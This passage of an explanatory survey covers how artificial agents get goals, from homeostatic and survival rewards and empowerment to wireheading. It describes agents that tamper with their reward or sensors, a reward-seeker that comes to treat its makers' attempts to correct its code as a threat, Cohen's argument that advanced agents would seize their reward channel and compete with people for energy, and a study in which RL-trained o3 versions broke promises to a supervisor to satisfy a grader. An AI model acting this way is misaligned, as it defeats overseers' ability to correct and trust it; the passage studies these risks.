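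### Goals that evolve without death

Selection can also act directly on objectives. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) maintains a population of reward functions written as short computer programs. A separate agent is trained on each reward function, and every agent is tested on all of them. A reward function survives if its own agent scores higher on it than every other agent and beats random behaviour. One language model selects which survivors to build on and what to try next, and another writes the new reward functions.

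Bolouri and colleagues tested this in a card-playing environment and three simulated physical ones, with three runs in each. On average, behavior in the final populations was about 1.8 times as diverse as in a version without the planning model. One agent with a cheetah-like body learned to run backwards without being told to.

The agents were also useful for new goals. A controller learned to switch between 15 finished agents on ten card tasks that were not used in their evolution. After 10,000 rounds of practice, it beat agents trained from scratch for 20,000 rounds in about 62% of comparisons.

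In *Habitats*, a goal survives if an agent can learn it and no agent trained on another goal is better at it, whether or not the goal keeps the agent alive. Running backwards passes this test, and running off a cliff might too, in an environment that had one. Nobody has to write the individual goals, but Bolouri and colleagues still had to decide what makes a goal worth keeping. Finding goals that keep an agent alive would require a different test, and some of the agents would probably have to fail it.

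### The price of selection

In the road example, selection works quickly because the danger is so great. Suppose instead that each crossing kills only one agent in 10,000. Over 20 crossings, just 0.2% of the agents that like crossing die. If the two grots start out equal in size and nothing else affects them, it takes about 2,300 generations for 99% of the population to dislike crossing. If each crossing kills one in ten, it takes three generations. In a population of only a few hundred, chance would often outweigh a difference as small as 0.2%. And if food across the road let the agents that cross have 1% more children, the liking for crossing would spread instead.

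In a simulation, all these deaths use up only computing time. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that running both loops takes a lot of it, because every change to the rewards requires new agents to live and learn. They avoid the slow loop by writing a reward for the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes. This works only in a simulation, because someone outside the world has to provide the reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, similarly reward agents for the success of others in proportion to how many genes they share.

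A population cannot learn from a danger that kills all of its members at once, because nobody is left to inherit the right values. It is then in the same position as a single agent. Kanagawa and Doya could learn from populations that died out only because they could compare those populations with other runs.

Even when selection works, it fits values to the past. Abrantes and colleagues note that as agents evolve, they change the world the others must survive in, so a reward that once led to many descendants may stop doing so. Evolution can adjust the reward in later generations, but each agent keeps the one it was born with. Kanagawa and Doya mention Darwin's observation that finches on the Galápagos, which had evolved without predators, were not afraid of people. If a dangerous visitor arrives, the finches living there must face it without that fear, even if their descendants eventually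 evolve it.

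## Can pain, hunger or curiosity stand in for survival?

Potapov and colleagues doubted that survival heuristics such as pain and hunger, whether they come from evolution or a designer, could replace survival itself as a goal. They thought an animal could endure pain or refuse a pleasure to stay alive only because it also has an "abstract fear of death".

Whether pain, hunger or curiosity can stand in for survival depends on how the agent uses these signals. An agent that avoids whatever hurts now will never accept dental treatment, but one that adds up all the pain it expects over the coming year might accept it to prevent a worse toothache later.

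### Hunger as a distance

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger and thirst. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function. Their agent has internal variables, such as energy and body temperature, each with an ideal level called its set point. The drive measures how far the variables are from their set points, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls.

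Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and the drive is the distance from it. A meal that raises the agent's energy from 6 to 8 cuts the drive from 4 to 2, so the agent gets a reward of 2. If the agent eats the same meal when its energy is already 10, its energy rises to 12 and the drive rises from 0 to 2, so the reward is -2.

For several variables *x*<sub>i</sub> with set points *x*<sub>i</sub>\*, the general formula is

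$$D(x)=\Bigl(\sum_i |x_i^{*}-x_i|^{n}\Bigr)^{1/m},\qquad r_t=D(x_t)-D(x_{t+1})$$

Keramati and Gutkin choose *n* > *m* > 1, which makes the agent behave more like an animal. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, for example, the drive for a single variable is the distance squared. A meal that takes energy from 6 to 8 gives a reward of 12, and a second meal, from 8 to 10, gives only 4. If the agent is also 4 units short of water, the second meal gives only about 0.5, much as a very thirsty animal loses interest in food. The agent also avoids gambles. At an energy of 6, a certain gain of 2 gives a reward of 12, but a coin flip between nothing and a gain of 4 gives 8 on average. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this caution protects animals from rare but severe shortages that could kill them.

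They also prove that an agent that maximises these rewards keeps its body as stable as it can, provided it discounts the future. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the rewards over an endless life add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t=D(x_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}D(x_{t+1})$$

The agent can't change its starting drive *D*(*x*<sub>0</sub>), so it can increase the total only by making its later drives smaller. Without discounting, the total would depend only on the agent's first and last drives, so an agent that nearly starved and then recovered would earn the same total as one that never went hungry.

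This answers part of the 2012 objection. Suppose an illness keeps an agent's drive at 3, and an operation would raise it to 5 for two steps and then bring it down to 0. The agent is penalized 2 for the rise and rewarded 5 for the later fall. With a discount of 0.9, the operation is worth −2 + 0.81 × 5 = 2.05 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent accepts the painful operation even though it has no fear of death. With a discount of 0.5, it would refuse. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example from biology, in which a fever moves body temperature away from its set point but helps to clear an infection.

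A hunger drive can also make an agent prefer death to survival. Suppose an agent at its set point loses one unit of energy, eats to regain it, and repeats this forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of that life is −1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + …, or about −0.53. If death ends the rewards, as it does for AIXI, a sudden and painless death has a value of 0, and an agent that knew of one would prefer it. The designer can prevent this by counting death as a very large rise in the drive, but that gives death an explicit value, which hunger was supposed to make unnecessary.

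### Dangers with and without a warning

An animal can't learn that a body temperature of 45°C is fatal by trying it. Keramati and Gutkin argue that it doesn't need to, because a rising drive acts as a punishment long before its temperature gets that high. They simulated an agent that started with no knowledge and could move its internal state up or down one unit at a time. Each step away from the set point was punished, which made the agent less likely to take that step again. It started 30 units from the set point and never got more than 40 units away in a million steps. In another simulation, of 100,000 agents over 1,500 steps, the largest distance was 61 units. That is impressive for agents with no knowledge of danger, but if 50 units had been fatal, at least one would have died.

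This works because hunger and overheating build up gradually, but the agent gets no such warning on the road that kills one traveller in ten. A safe crossing leaves its energy and temperature roughly unchanged, so the agent gets about the same reward as it would for staying at home, just as it did under the survival value function.

The drive also covers only the variables its designer included. If a poisonous berry raises energy from 6 to 8 while destroying the agent's liver, the agent gets a reward of 2, the same as for a wholesome berry. The designer could add a variable for liver health, but the agent would still have to connect the damage with a berry it ate hours earlier. Rats have built-in help with this, as Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Breaching the Bottleneck*. A rat that falls sick long after drinking flavoured water will blame the flavour, even if it also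 saw lights and heard sounds as it drank.

Even with a complete set of variables, an agent would still have to measure them in time. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that because digestion is slow, animals use the taste of food to estimate what it will do for them. This would explain why they like saccharin, which is sweet but contains no energy. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals made the opposite mistake. They learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but took no interest in a key that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. The water in the stomach would have met their need, but they couldn't taste it. An artificial agent may even be able to alter its own readings. Metoyer (2026) found in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that agents with a button to reset their needs rarely learned their task.

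Yoshida and colleagues nevertheless report that homeostatic rewards now work with camera images, with continuous movement and on real robots. Simulated bodies have learned to move around simply because they had to fetch food. Agents can also learn to prepare for a need, for instance by warming up when a bell signals that cold is coming. In one project, separate learners for each need competed to choose the agent's next action, which helped the agent in complex environments. Researchers have also modelled addiction and some features of depression as faults in the drive. Exploration is harder than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because an agent that has found water must keep returning to it while it looks for food.

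The agent needs no reward from outside its body, which Yoshida and colleagues present as an advantage, but somebody still has to choose the variables and the set points. This is easy for a robot's battery, but doing it for everything that could destroy the robot is about as hard as the original problem.

### A reward derived from the chance of survival

The shape of the drive in the formula above was chosen partly to match how animals behave. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) instead derives a reward from the chance of survival. Let *p*(*s*) be the chance that an agent in situation *s* is still alive at the next step. If the agent knows which situations it will pass through, its chance of surviving all of them is the product of these chances. Reinforcement learners add up rewards, and logarithms turn products into sums, so Yoshida sets the reward to log *p*(*s*).

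When the agent doesn't know exactly which situations it will meet, the expected total reward is only a lower bound:

$$\log P(\text{alive after }T\text{ steps})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p(s_t)\Bigr]$$

An agent that maximises the right-hand side usually also achieves a high value on the left, but not always. Suppose one plan gives a 40% chance of survival. A second plan leads with equal probability to a place where the chance is 90% or to one where it is 1%, so its overall chance is 45.5%. The average logarithm is −0.92 for the first plan and −2.36 for the second, so the agent picks the first, even though the second gives it a better chance of survival.

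Each crossing of the dangerous road now gives the agent a reward of log 0.9, about −0.105, even when it arrives safely, while a step at home gives a reward of 0. The reward therefore works like an inherited dislike of roads, except that the actual risk determines its size.

Yoshida tested the reward in a grid of nine squares with a battery, some food and some poison. The battery lost one unit per step and gained five from food. The chance of surviving a step was highest with the battery at 60, fell to about 67% at 40 or 80, and was about 3% when the battery was empty. Eating poison halved that chance. Agents that acted at random usually died within 25 steps. Trained agents lived much longer, kept the battery near 60 and typically ate no poison, although nobody had told them which objects were food and which were poison.

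The reward for the battery is −(*E* − 60)²/1000, where *E* is the battery level. This penalizes the squared distance from a set point, as in the homeostatic theory. So a designer who knows how each internal variable affects the chance of survival has a principled way to choose the shape of the drive.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a program that gave a dead agent 0 from then on could again teach it to prefer death. Yoshida's derivation avoids this by counting the danger at every step of the plan, including steps the agent may not live to take.

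To use the formula, the designer must know *p*(*s*) for every situation the agent may meet. Yoshida assumes that the agent has this information from the start and suggests that evolution might provide it. In the experiment, each death also began a new episode, so the learner had thousands of lives. The method therefore turns knowledge of danger into good rewards, but the lone agent of 2012 starts without that knowledge.

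### Curiosity

Hunger gives an agent a clear goal. But an agent with only homeostatic rewards has little reason to explore once it is well fed, even though a good time to look for a second water hole is before the first one dries up. Curiosity could give the agent a reason to explore before it is in need.

Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, compares drives such as hunger with drives such as curiosity. Hunger depends on the state of the body, goes away after a meal and comes back later. Curiosity depends on what the agent knows. Depending on the design, it may reward the agent for meeting something new, for finding its predictions wrong, or for getting better at a skill. Once the agent has learned a fact, its curiosity about it usually goes away for good. Unlike a meal, which helps at once, knowledge may not help for years, so it is hard to test whether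 a form of curiosity is useful. Baldassarre suggests letting a robot explore without a task, then measuring how well it performs tasks it didn't know about while exploring.

The delay is also a reason to build in curiosity. Potapov and colleagues point out that an agent without built-in curiosity may discover that seeking knowledge helps it survive, but it has to stay alive until then.

Curiosity can also shorten the agent's life, because what it has never tried may be deadly. Once an agent has handled every safe object in a room, a frayed electrical cable may be the most interesting thing left. The thorough explorers that Cohen and colleagues studied face more danger, because they have to keep going back to the cable. A curiosity that fades exposes the agent to each danger fewer times, but it still rewards dangerous and harmless surprises alike.

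A designer can combine the two drives, and Yoshida and colleagues describe them as complementary. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) likewise notes that internal needs still guide an agent when there is nothing new to see. But a designer who combines the drives has to decide how much hunger the agent should accept in exchange for a discovery.

### Keeping options open

Empowerment rewards an agent for being able to affect what it will perceive. The Alignment Forum post *What/who would you like to become in a thousand subjective years?* quotes the original hypothesis that one simple utility function might help many kinds of creature survive. The post argues that no brain could plan directly for something as distant as its number of descendants. Being able to do many things is useful for almost any goal and is much easier to judge.

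The definition comes from information theory. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions could carry to its later percepts:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here *A* is the agent's action, *S*′ is its next percept, and *I* measures how much one could learn about the action from the percept. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that empowerment is 2 bits if four actions reliably lead to four different percepts. If walls block three of the four directions, the agent can only stay put or step out, which leaves 1 bit. Over two moves on an open grid, it can reach nine squares, which gives log<sub>2</sub> 9, or about 3.2 bits. Because the formula takes a maximum, only the agent's options count, so someone who stays in an unlocked room all day is as empowered as someone who keeps walking in and out.

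A dead agent has no empowerment, because every action leads to the same result. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) concludes that empowered agents should avoid death and anything else likely to reduce their options, such as injury. This is attractive because nobody has to list the dangers or choose a value for death. But the agent still has to predict where its actions lead, and empowerment gives it no reason to avoid a road it wrongly believes is safe.

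Even with perfect knowledge, an agent that maximises empowerment may take risks that it would refuse if its goal were survival. Suppose it has 4 distinguishable options on its side of the road (2 bits of empowerment) and 16 on the other (4 bits). Death leaves it with 0 bits, so if it maximises its expected empowerment after the crossing, it will accept any risk of death below 50%.

The agent's behaviour also depends on how far ahead the designer makes it look and which percepts the designer chooses to count. If the battery will last 50 more steps and the agent calculates its empowerment over only the next three, it has no reason to recharge. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the sensor as the part of the formula that determines what the agent tries to control. An agent that counts only its location will look for places from which it can go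 anywhere, and may ignore damage that doesn't affect its movement.

### Do universal agents seek empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that a universal agent has this drive already. They study Self-AIXI, which *Self-Predictive Universal AI* introduced as an alternative to AIXI. Instead of searching through every possible plan, Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions and uses those predictions to choose better ones. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the difference between the predicted actions and the best ones, and show that the same difference appears in a formula for empowerment:

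$$\text{variational empowerment}=\text{empowerment}-\text{difference between predicted and best actions}$$

Researchers use variational empowerment as an approximation because exact empowerment is very hard to compute. As the agent learns, the approximation rises to the exact value. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises empowerment and that it may therefore seek power for its own sake, as well as for the rewards that power can bring.

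The result depends on strong conditions. The true environment must be among the agent's hypotheses, the agent needs unlimited computing power and memory, and it must be able to approximate its empowerment. The paper contains no experiments.

The conclusion also seems too strong even under these conditions. When the difference shrinks, the approximation gets better, but the agent's actual empowerment may stay the same or fall. For example, AIXI might have a choice between a locked room, where it would receive a reward of 1 at every step but could do nothing else, and the outside, where it could do a thousand things for a reward of 0.5. Once it was sure of this, it would go into the room. A universal agent will often want more options because they help it get reward, but it will give them up when they don't. To make it value options for themselves, a designer would have to put empowerment in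 its utility function.

### Is an animal one large survival heuristic?

Potapov and colleagues wrote that natural intelligence is itself "one large survival heuristic" and, unlike an agent with built-in drives, does not maximise a given value function. They seem to mean that evolution shaped the whole animal, including how it learns, and that no single quantity inside it has to represent its goal.

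A simulation by Arnold and colleagues shows how such an agent could come about. The agent has ten steps to reach a target one unit away, and its reward at the end depends on how close it gets. It sees the target through rotated coordinates, so moving up might make the target appear to move left. The rotation differs in each life, so the agent has to relearn it every time. An ordinary reinforcement learner needed more than 3,000 attempts.

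Arnold and colleagues then evolved a population of 100 neural networks for 1,500 generations. The networks could learn from reward, but they could also evolve connections that changed other connections in response to what the agent saw and did. These connections had no access to the reward. In the first few generations, the networks learned mainly from reward. The other kind of learning gradually took over, and in the run the researchers examined most closely, learning from reward had stopped by the end. The final agent scored above 0.9 out of 1 within five attempts and learned over 300 times faster than the ordinary learner.

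The evolved agents began with a small experiment. On their first attempt, they all set off in much the same direction, wherever the target was. The target's apparent shift revealed the rotation, and they then curved towards it. They no longer needed a reward to judge whether they were doing well, because evolution had built the right assumptions about the task into how they learned.

This supports the 2012 claim in one respect, since an agent can pursue a goal effectively without maximising any reward during its life. But evolution was still maximising a given function, because the researchers selected the agents with the highest average reward. When they removed learning from reward at the start, evolution made no progress in 1,500 generations. They also helped evolution with mutations based on what the parents had learned, which they admit is biologically implausible. The task was also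 very simple, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for a goal as broad as survival.

A large heuristic can also be wrong in the same way as a small one. If the target became harmful, so that reaching it brought a penalty, an ordinary reinforcement learner would eventually learn to avoid it. The evolved agent would keep heading straight for it, because the reward no longer affects what it learns.

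## Why do agents exploit value functions written in advance?

A designer who can't write down survival as a goal may write down something close to it, such as avoiding pain or keeping a battery charged. Potapov and colleagues objected that the agent would then be motivated "not to survive, but to maximize the given value function", which can happen without any malfunction. They thought the same problem would arise with friendliness to humans.

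A robot whose goal is to keep the reading on its pain sensor as low as possible can stay away from hot stoves, wear gloves, or cut the wire to the sensor. Cutting the wire gives the lowest reading, so the robot cuts it. The robot may know that its designer meant the sensor to protect it. This knowledge helps it predict that the designer will try to repair the wire, but the formula that ranks its plans doesn't include the designer's wishes.

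Making the robot more intelligent can make the problem worse. Suppose it has 1,000 possible plans. The substitute goal scores 999 of them exactly as the designer would, between 0 and 0.9, but gives the last one a 1 when the designer would give it a 0. A robot that considers ten plans at random and picks the one with the highest score has a 1% chance of picking the bad plan. The chance rises to 50% if it considers 500 plans, and to 100% if it considers them all. A designer who tested only the robot that considers ten plans would probably notice nothing wrong.

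Ring and Orseau give the example of a designer who wants a robot to explore and rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon learns to do both by driving in circles. A reward function that rewards only reaching new places might fix this. But no reward function helps if the agent can change the reward signal itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word "wireheading" only for this kind of tampering. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of looking for food.

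### The delusion box

To study wireheading in universal agents, Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action on the world and a program for the box. The world's output passes through this program before it reaches the agent. At first the program changes nothing. The agent doesn't know the box exists, but can find out by exploring.

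A reward-seeking agent such as AIXI would program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. To see when it would start, let *p* be its probability that the box exists and *r* the average reward it expects without using it. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if not, so the attempt is worth at least *p*. If it ignores the box, it gets *r* if the box exists and at best 1 if not, which is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*). The agent therefore prefers the box once

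$$p>pr+(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, once}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If the agent already earns *r* = 0.5 per step, the threshold is 2/3, and at *r* = 0.9 it rises to about 91%. The agent might switch at a lower probability, because the calculation uses the worst case for trying the box and the best case for ignoring it. If a failed attempt lost the agent no reward, any probability above zero would be enough.

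*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, includes a small grid world with a similar exploit. One tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads about 10<sup>16</sup>, far more than it could get by following the rules. Stepping on that tile is the rational choice for an agent whose only goal is reward.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to tamper with, but it uses its observations to judge whether it has reached its goal, and the box can fake those. Its score also halves with every step. Suppose its goal is to see the view from a mountaintop, which takes ten steps to climb, and the box could show it the same view after one step. If the agent thinks the box will work with probability *p*, the climb is worth 2<sup>−10</sup> and the box is worth *p* × 2<sup>−1</sup>, so the agent uses the box once *p* exceeds 1/512, or about 0.2%.

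The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do so long before it understands its world. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of its remaining hypotheses, so a hypothesis that starts with a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup> takes about n errors to learn. Suppose all worlds that contain a box have a combined weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, and the agent's actual world has a weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup>. The agent will then need about 20 errors to discover the box and about 1,000 to learn to predict the world without using the box.

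Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It seeks observations that rule out hypotheses, and a program it wrote itself can provide few of them. It might try the box to see how it works, but continued use would hide the rest of the world, where there is more to learn.

The four agents also differ in what they lose by using the box. The reward-seeker can replace its reward and leave the rest of the percept unchanged, so it can still see its surroundings. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still think clearly. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see their surroundings.

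Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that its utility function is too specialised for most of the jobs people would want an agent to do. The agent won't fool itself about the world, but nothing in its utility function stops it from experimenting on people out of curiosity. Hibbard adds that the arguments about the box look formal but are not complete proofs. The argument about the reward-seeker is simple enough that this hardly matters, but the argument about the prediction-seeker is less rigorous.

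### An agent that can see its own code

The agents discussed so far risk nothing by using the box, because nothing in the world can harm them. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside the world, where other things can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the world runs whatever code is there, and every percept includes a copy of the current code.

Their survival agent, which values only keeping its program intact, gets its 1 or 0 by comparing this copy with its original code. This puts the survival value function in a form the agent can check. Unlike an agent that dies, it can later find a record of the damage if something restores its code.

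The survival agent has some reason to explore, since understanding its world helps it avoid more dangers. But because it persistently avoids any action it expects to delete its code, it can get stuck in a simple routine and never learn things that would have helped it survive.

An agent that tries to preserve its own code has little use for the delusion box, because false percepts don't warn it of threats. This is partly because Ring and Orseau let the box alter everything in a percept except the copy of the agent's code. If the agent could make the box show an intact copy forever, it would have no reason to protect the real code.

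Ring and Orseau consider how a reward-seeker behaves when its code is at risk, in a special case where only two programs can occupy the agent's place, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give a reward of 0. They also assume that the box can fake the reward without hiding any information about the world. An optimal reward-seeker that knows all this sets the box to give a reward of 1, so it gets 1 as long as its code is intact and 0 if the simpleton replaces it. These rewards equal the survival agent's utilities, so the two agents behave identically.

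The agent here ends up devoted to survival, although it was built to pursue something else. This is the reverse of what Potapov and colleagues feared in 2012, that an agent built to survive would pursue another goal. Its makers can no longer influence it with rewards because it already has the maximum, and they become a threat to it if they want to correct its code.

The proof covers only an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way, but they don't prove it. The other agents are harder to predict. Before using the box, a goal-seeker might seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A prediction-seeker has to look at the world to notice threats, but each look risks a wrong prediction.

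### Valuing the world instead of the percept

Hibbard thought the problem came from utility functions that score what the agent observes. By contrast, when his dogs were out of sight but he was confident they were resting happily in the kitchen, he cared about the dogs themselves, not about seeing them. A delusion box that showed him happy dogs wouldn't help the real ones, and would make it harder to look after them.

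He therefore proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its world and then apply its utility function to the model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a similar design, in which the agent uses its current reward device to score the predicted outcome of each plan. A plan to hack the device then gets a low score, because the device scores the plan before it is hacked. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues (2016) similarly conclude that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences of each change and judges them by its current utility function.

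Hibbard supports his proposal with two worked examples, not a general proof. The proposal also requires the designer to know something about the environment, which is a serious limitation for universal agents. A utility function about dogs, for example, needs a way to find the dogs in whatever model the agent learns, such as pictures or a description. The designer of a chess agent knows the whole environment and can program this exactly. The designer of an agent for the physical world knows enough to write descriptions that will probably match something in the agent's model. Hibbard says that defining such a utility function is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment.

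The designer of an unbiased universal agent can write a utility function that scores percepts. Such a function works in any environment, but the agent can satisfy it with false percepts. Scoring the world instead avoids this problem but requires prior assumptions about the world. Potapov and colleagues made a similar point when they wrote that nobody can precisely specify survival or friendliness for an intelligence that has no bias.

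### Why is friendliness harder to write down than survival?

Ring and Orseau could define survival with a single comparison between two pieces of code, but nobody has found anything similar for friendliness. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, which Potapov and colleagues cite on this point, Yudkowsky (2011) thought that the problem could be solved, but not simply, and recommended that the agent learn human values in detail. He noted that people who first hear of the problem often propose a simple design that they think would be enough.

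One difficulty is that people care about many things. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, happiness and truth. Arbital's *Complexity of value* argues that this list would not fit into a page of computer code, because many of its terms seem to have no simple definition, though it adds that nobody can establish this for certain without first settling some questions in ethics. An agent whose value function included every item except truth would have no objection to keeping people happy with comforting lies.

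A designer might hope to avoid defining happiness by training the agent to recognise it. Hibbard once suggested building in recognition of human faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that such an agent would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky quotes Hibbard's objection that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would certainly not be fooled by microscopic pictures.

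Hibbard is probably right about the pictures. But a recogniser that is extremely accurate on ordinary faces can still misclassify things that nobody has ever built, and a maximiser would search for those errors. Even a perfect smile recogniser would count the smiles of people whom the agent had drugged or forced to smile.

Selection also doesn't favor friendliness the way it favors survival. Agents with a bad substitute for survival tend to die, which removes their values from the population. An agent with a bad substitute for friendliness may do very well, so somebody has to notice the mistake and correct it.

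### Would an advanced agent interfere with its own reward?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with its reward even if it treated reward as a clue to what people want. Such an agent might seem safer than the reward-seeker with the delusion box, which sought reward regardless of what that reward was supposed to mean.

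"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic display that always shows an accurate number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. After a while, the agent has two explanations for its past rewards: they may depend on the number on the display or on the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been the same, so the agent tests the explanations by holding a sheet of paper with a number on it in front of the camera. If the display shows 0.4, the sheet has a 1 on it and the reward is 1, then the reward depends on what the camera sees. From then on, the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera.

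The designer intended the reward as information about the world, but the agent can never observe anything that refutes the idea that the reward signal itself is the goal. The agent hasn't misunderstood anything, because its reward really does come through the camera. A better measure of goodness wouldn't help, since the display already measures goodness perfectly.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, explains that this would be dangerous because the agent could never be completely sure of its future rewards. Asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering humans might damage the camera, and the agent could always reduce the risk a little by using more energy. It would therefore compete with people for the energy they need to live.

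In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
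4. Tests are cheap.
5. Some course of action would give the agent enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest that it is possible to win.

The third assumption fails for an agent that only plays chess, because the hypothesis "I get a reward for winning" is much simpler than one about a computer on Earth that simulates the game and could be tampered with. An agent that works in the physical world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

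The bias needed to keep the agent from testing the camera hypothesis depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the camera hypothesis is 10 bits longer than the display hypothesis, which gives it a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The agent gives up one step's reward to run the test, and control of the camera would raise its reward from 0.5 to 1 per step. The test is worth running if the agent plans more than roughly 1,000 steps ahead. If the difference is 30 bits, it must plan more than a billion steps ahead.

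Cohen argues that it might not help for the designers to hold up the paper themselves and press a button to tell the agent that this reward doesn't count, because the agent could adopt the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Repeated corrections might make this hypothesis so complicated that the agent never takes it seriously, and he would like researchers to investigate this possibility.

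Designing an agent to care only about the next hour is a more promising approach, because a test would use up much of that hour and an hour is too short to seize much power. But Cohen warns that the agent might try to break the clock that marks the end of the hour. The argument doesn't cover every kind of advanced AI. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction.

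Alex Turner makes a more basic objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the common training methods Turner discusses, reward changes the agent's behaviour, but this doesn't mean the agent wants reward. The interviewer compares this to breeding the most obedient dog from each litter, which makes the dogs more obedient without teaching any of them to want to be chosen. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their goal.

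Cohen answers that an agent which has to learn new tasks as it goes must treat some of its observations as evidence of what it should do, and it can tamper with those observations. An agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games, for example, has to watch the score. He thinks evolution is a poor comparison because it is slow and learns only from lives people have actually lived. A learning algorithm can also test behaviour in imagined situations.

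Turner's objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. It is a reasonable warning against assuming that trained systems will want reward, but it doesn't rule out that some do. The last two of Cohen's assumptions are the hardest to check, and the predicted catastrophe depends on them. Cohen expects that an agent too weak to take over would avoid visible tampering, because people would shut it down. Good behaviour from such an agent would therefore be only weak evidence against his argument.

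There is now some evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model give more weight to what its grader rewards, at least before safety training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, so that one would believe the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other would believe the reverse. They then gave the copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.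 The late version also sided more with the grader on questions of coding style, averaged over 14 tests, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The experiment doesn't show whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and it didn't test whether the model would seize control of the grader.

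## How could an agent learn better values during its life?

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that, unlike AIXI, is unsure of its goal. It starts with a set of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. It updates those probabilities from experience, much as AIXI updates its beliefs about the world.

To choose an action, the agent considers every history that could follow, asks how probable each utility function would be after that history, and takes the average:

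$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid \text{past},a)\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

*P*(*h* | past, *a*) is the chance that action *a* leads to the complete history *h*. *P*(*u* | *h*) is the probability the agent would give to the utility function *u* after living through *h*.

A forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, illustrates the idea with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at work or at home. Suppose the drone assigns 60% probability to a utility function that scores 1 for delivering to the office and 0 for delivering to the house, and 40% to a function that does the reverse. Flying straight to the office has an expected utility of 0.6, and flying straight to the house has 0.4. If the drone phones the customer first, it will know where to go, but the sandwich will get a little cold, so a correct delivery will score only 0.9. That is still higher than the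 expected utility of flying straight to either place, so the drone phones first.

The drone phones because the formula weighs each future by the probabilities that would hold in that future. If the drone used today's probabilities throughout, going to the office after the call would be worth only 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, even if the customer had just said they were at the office, so the call would look like a waste of time.

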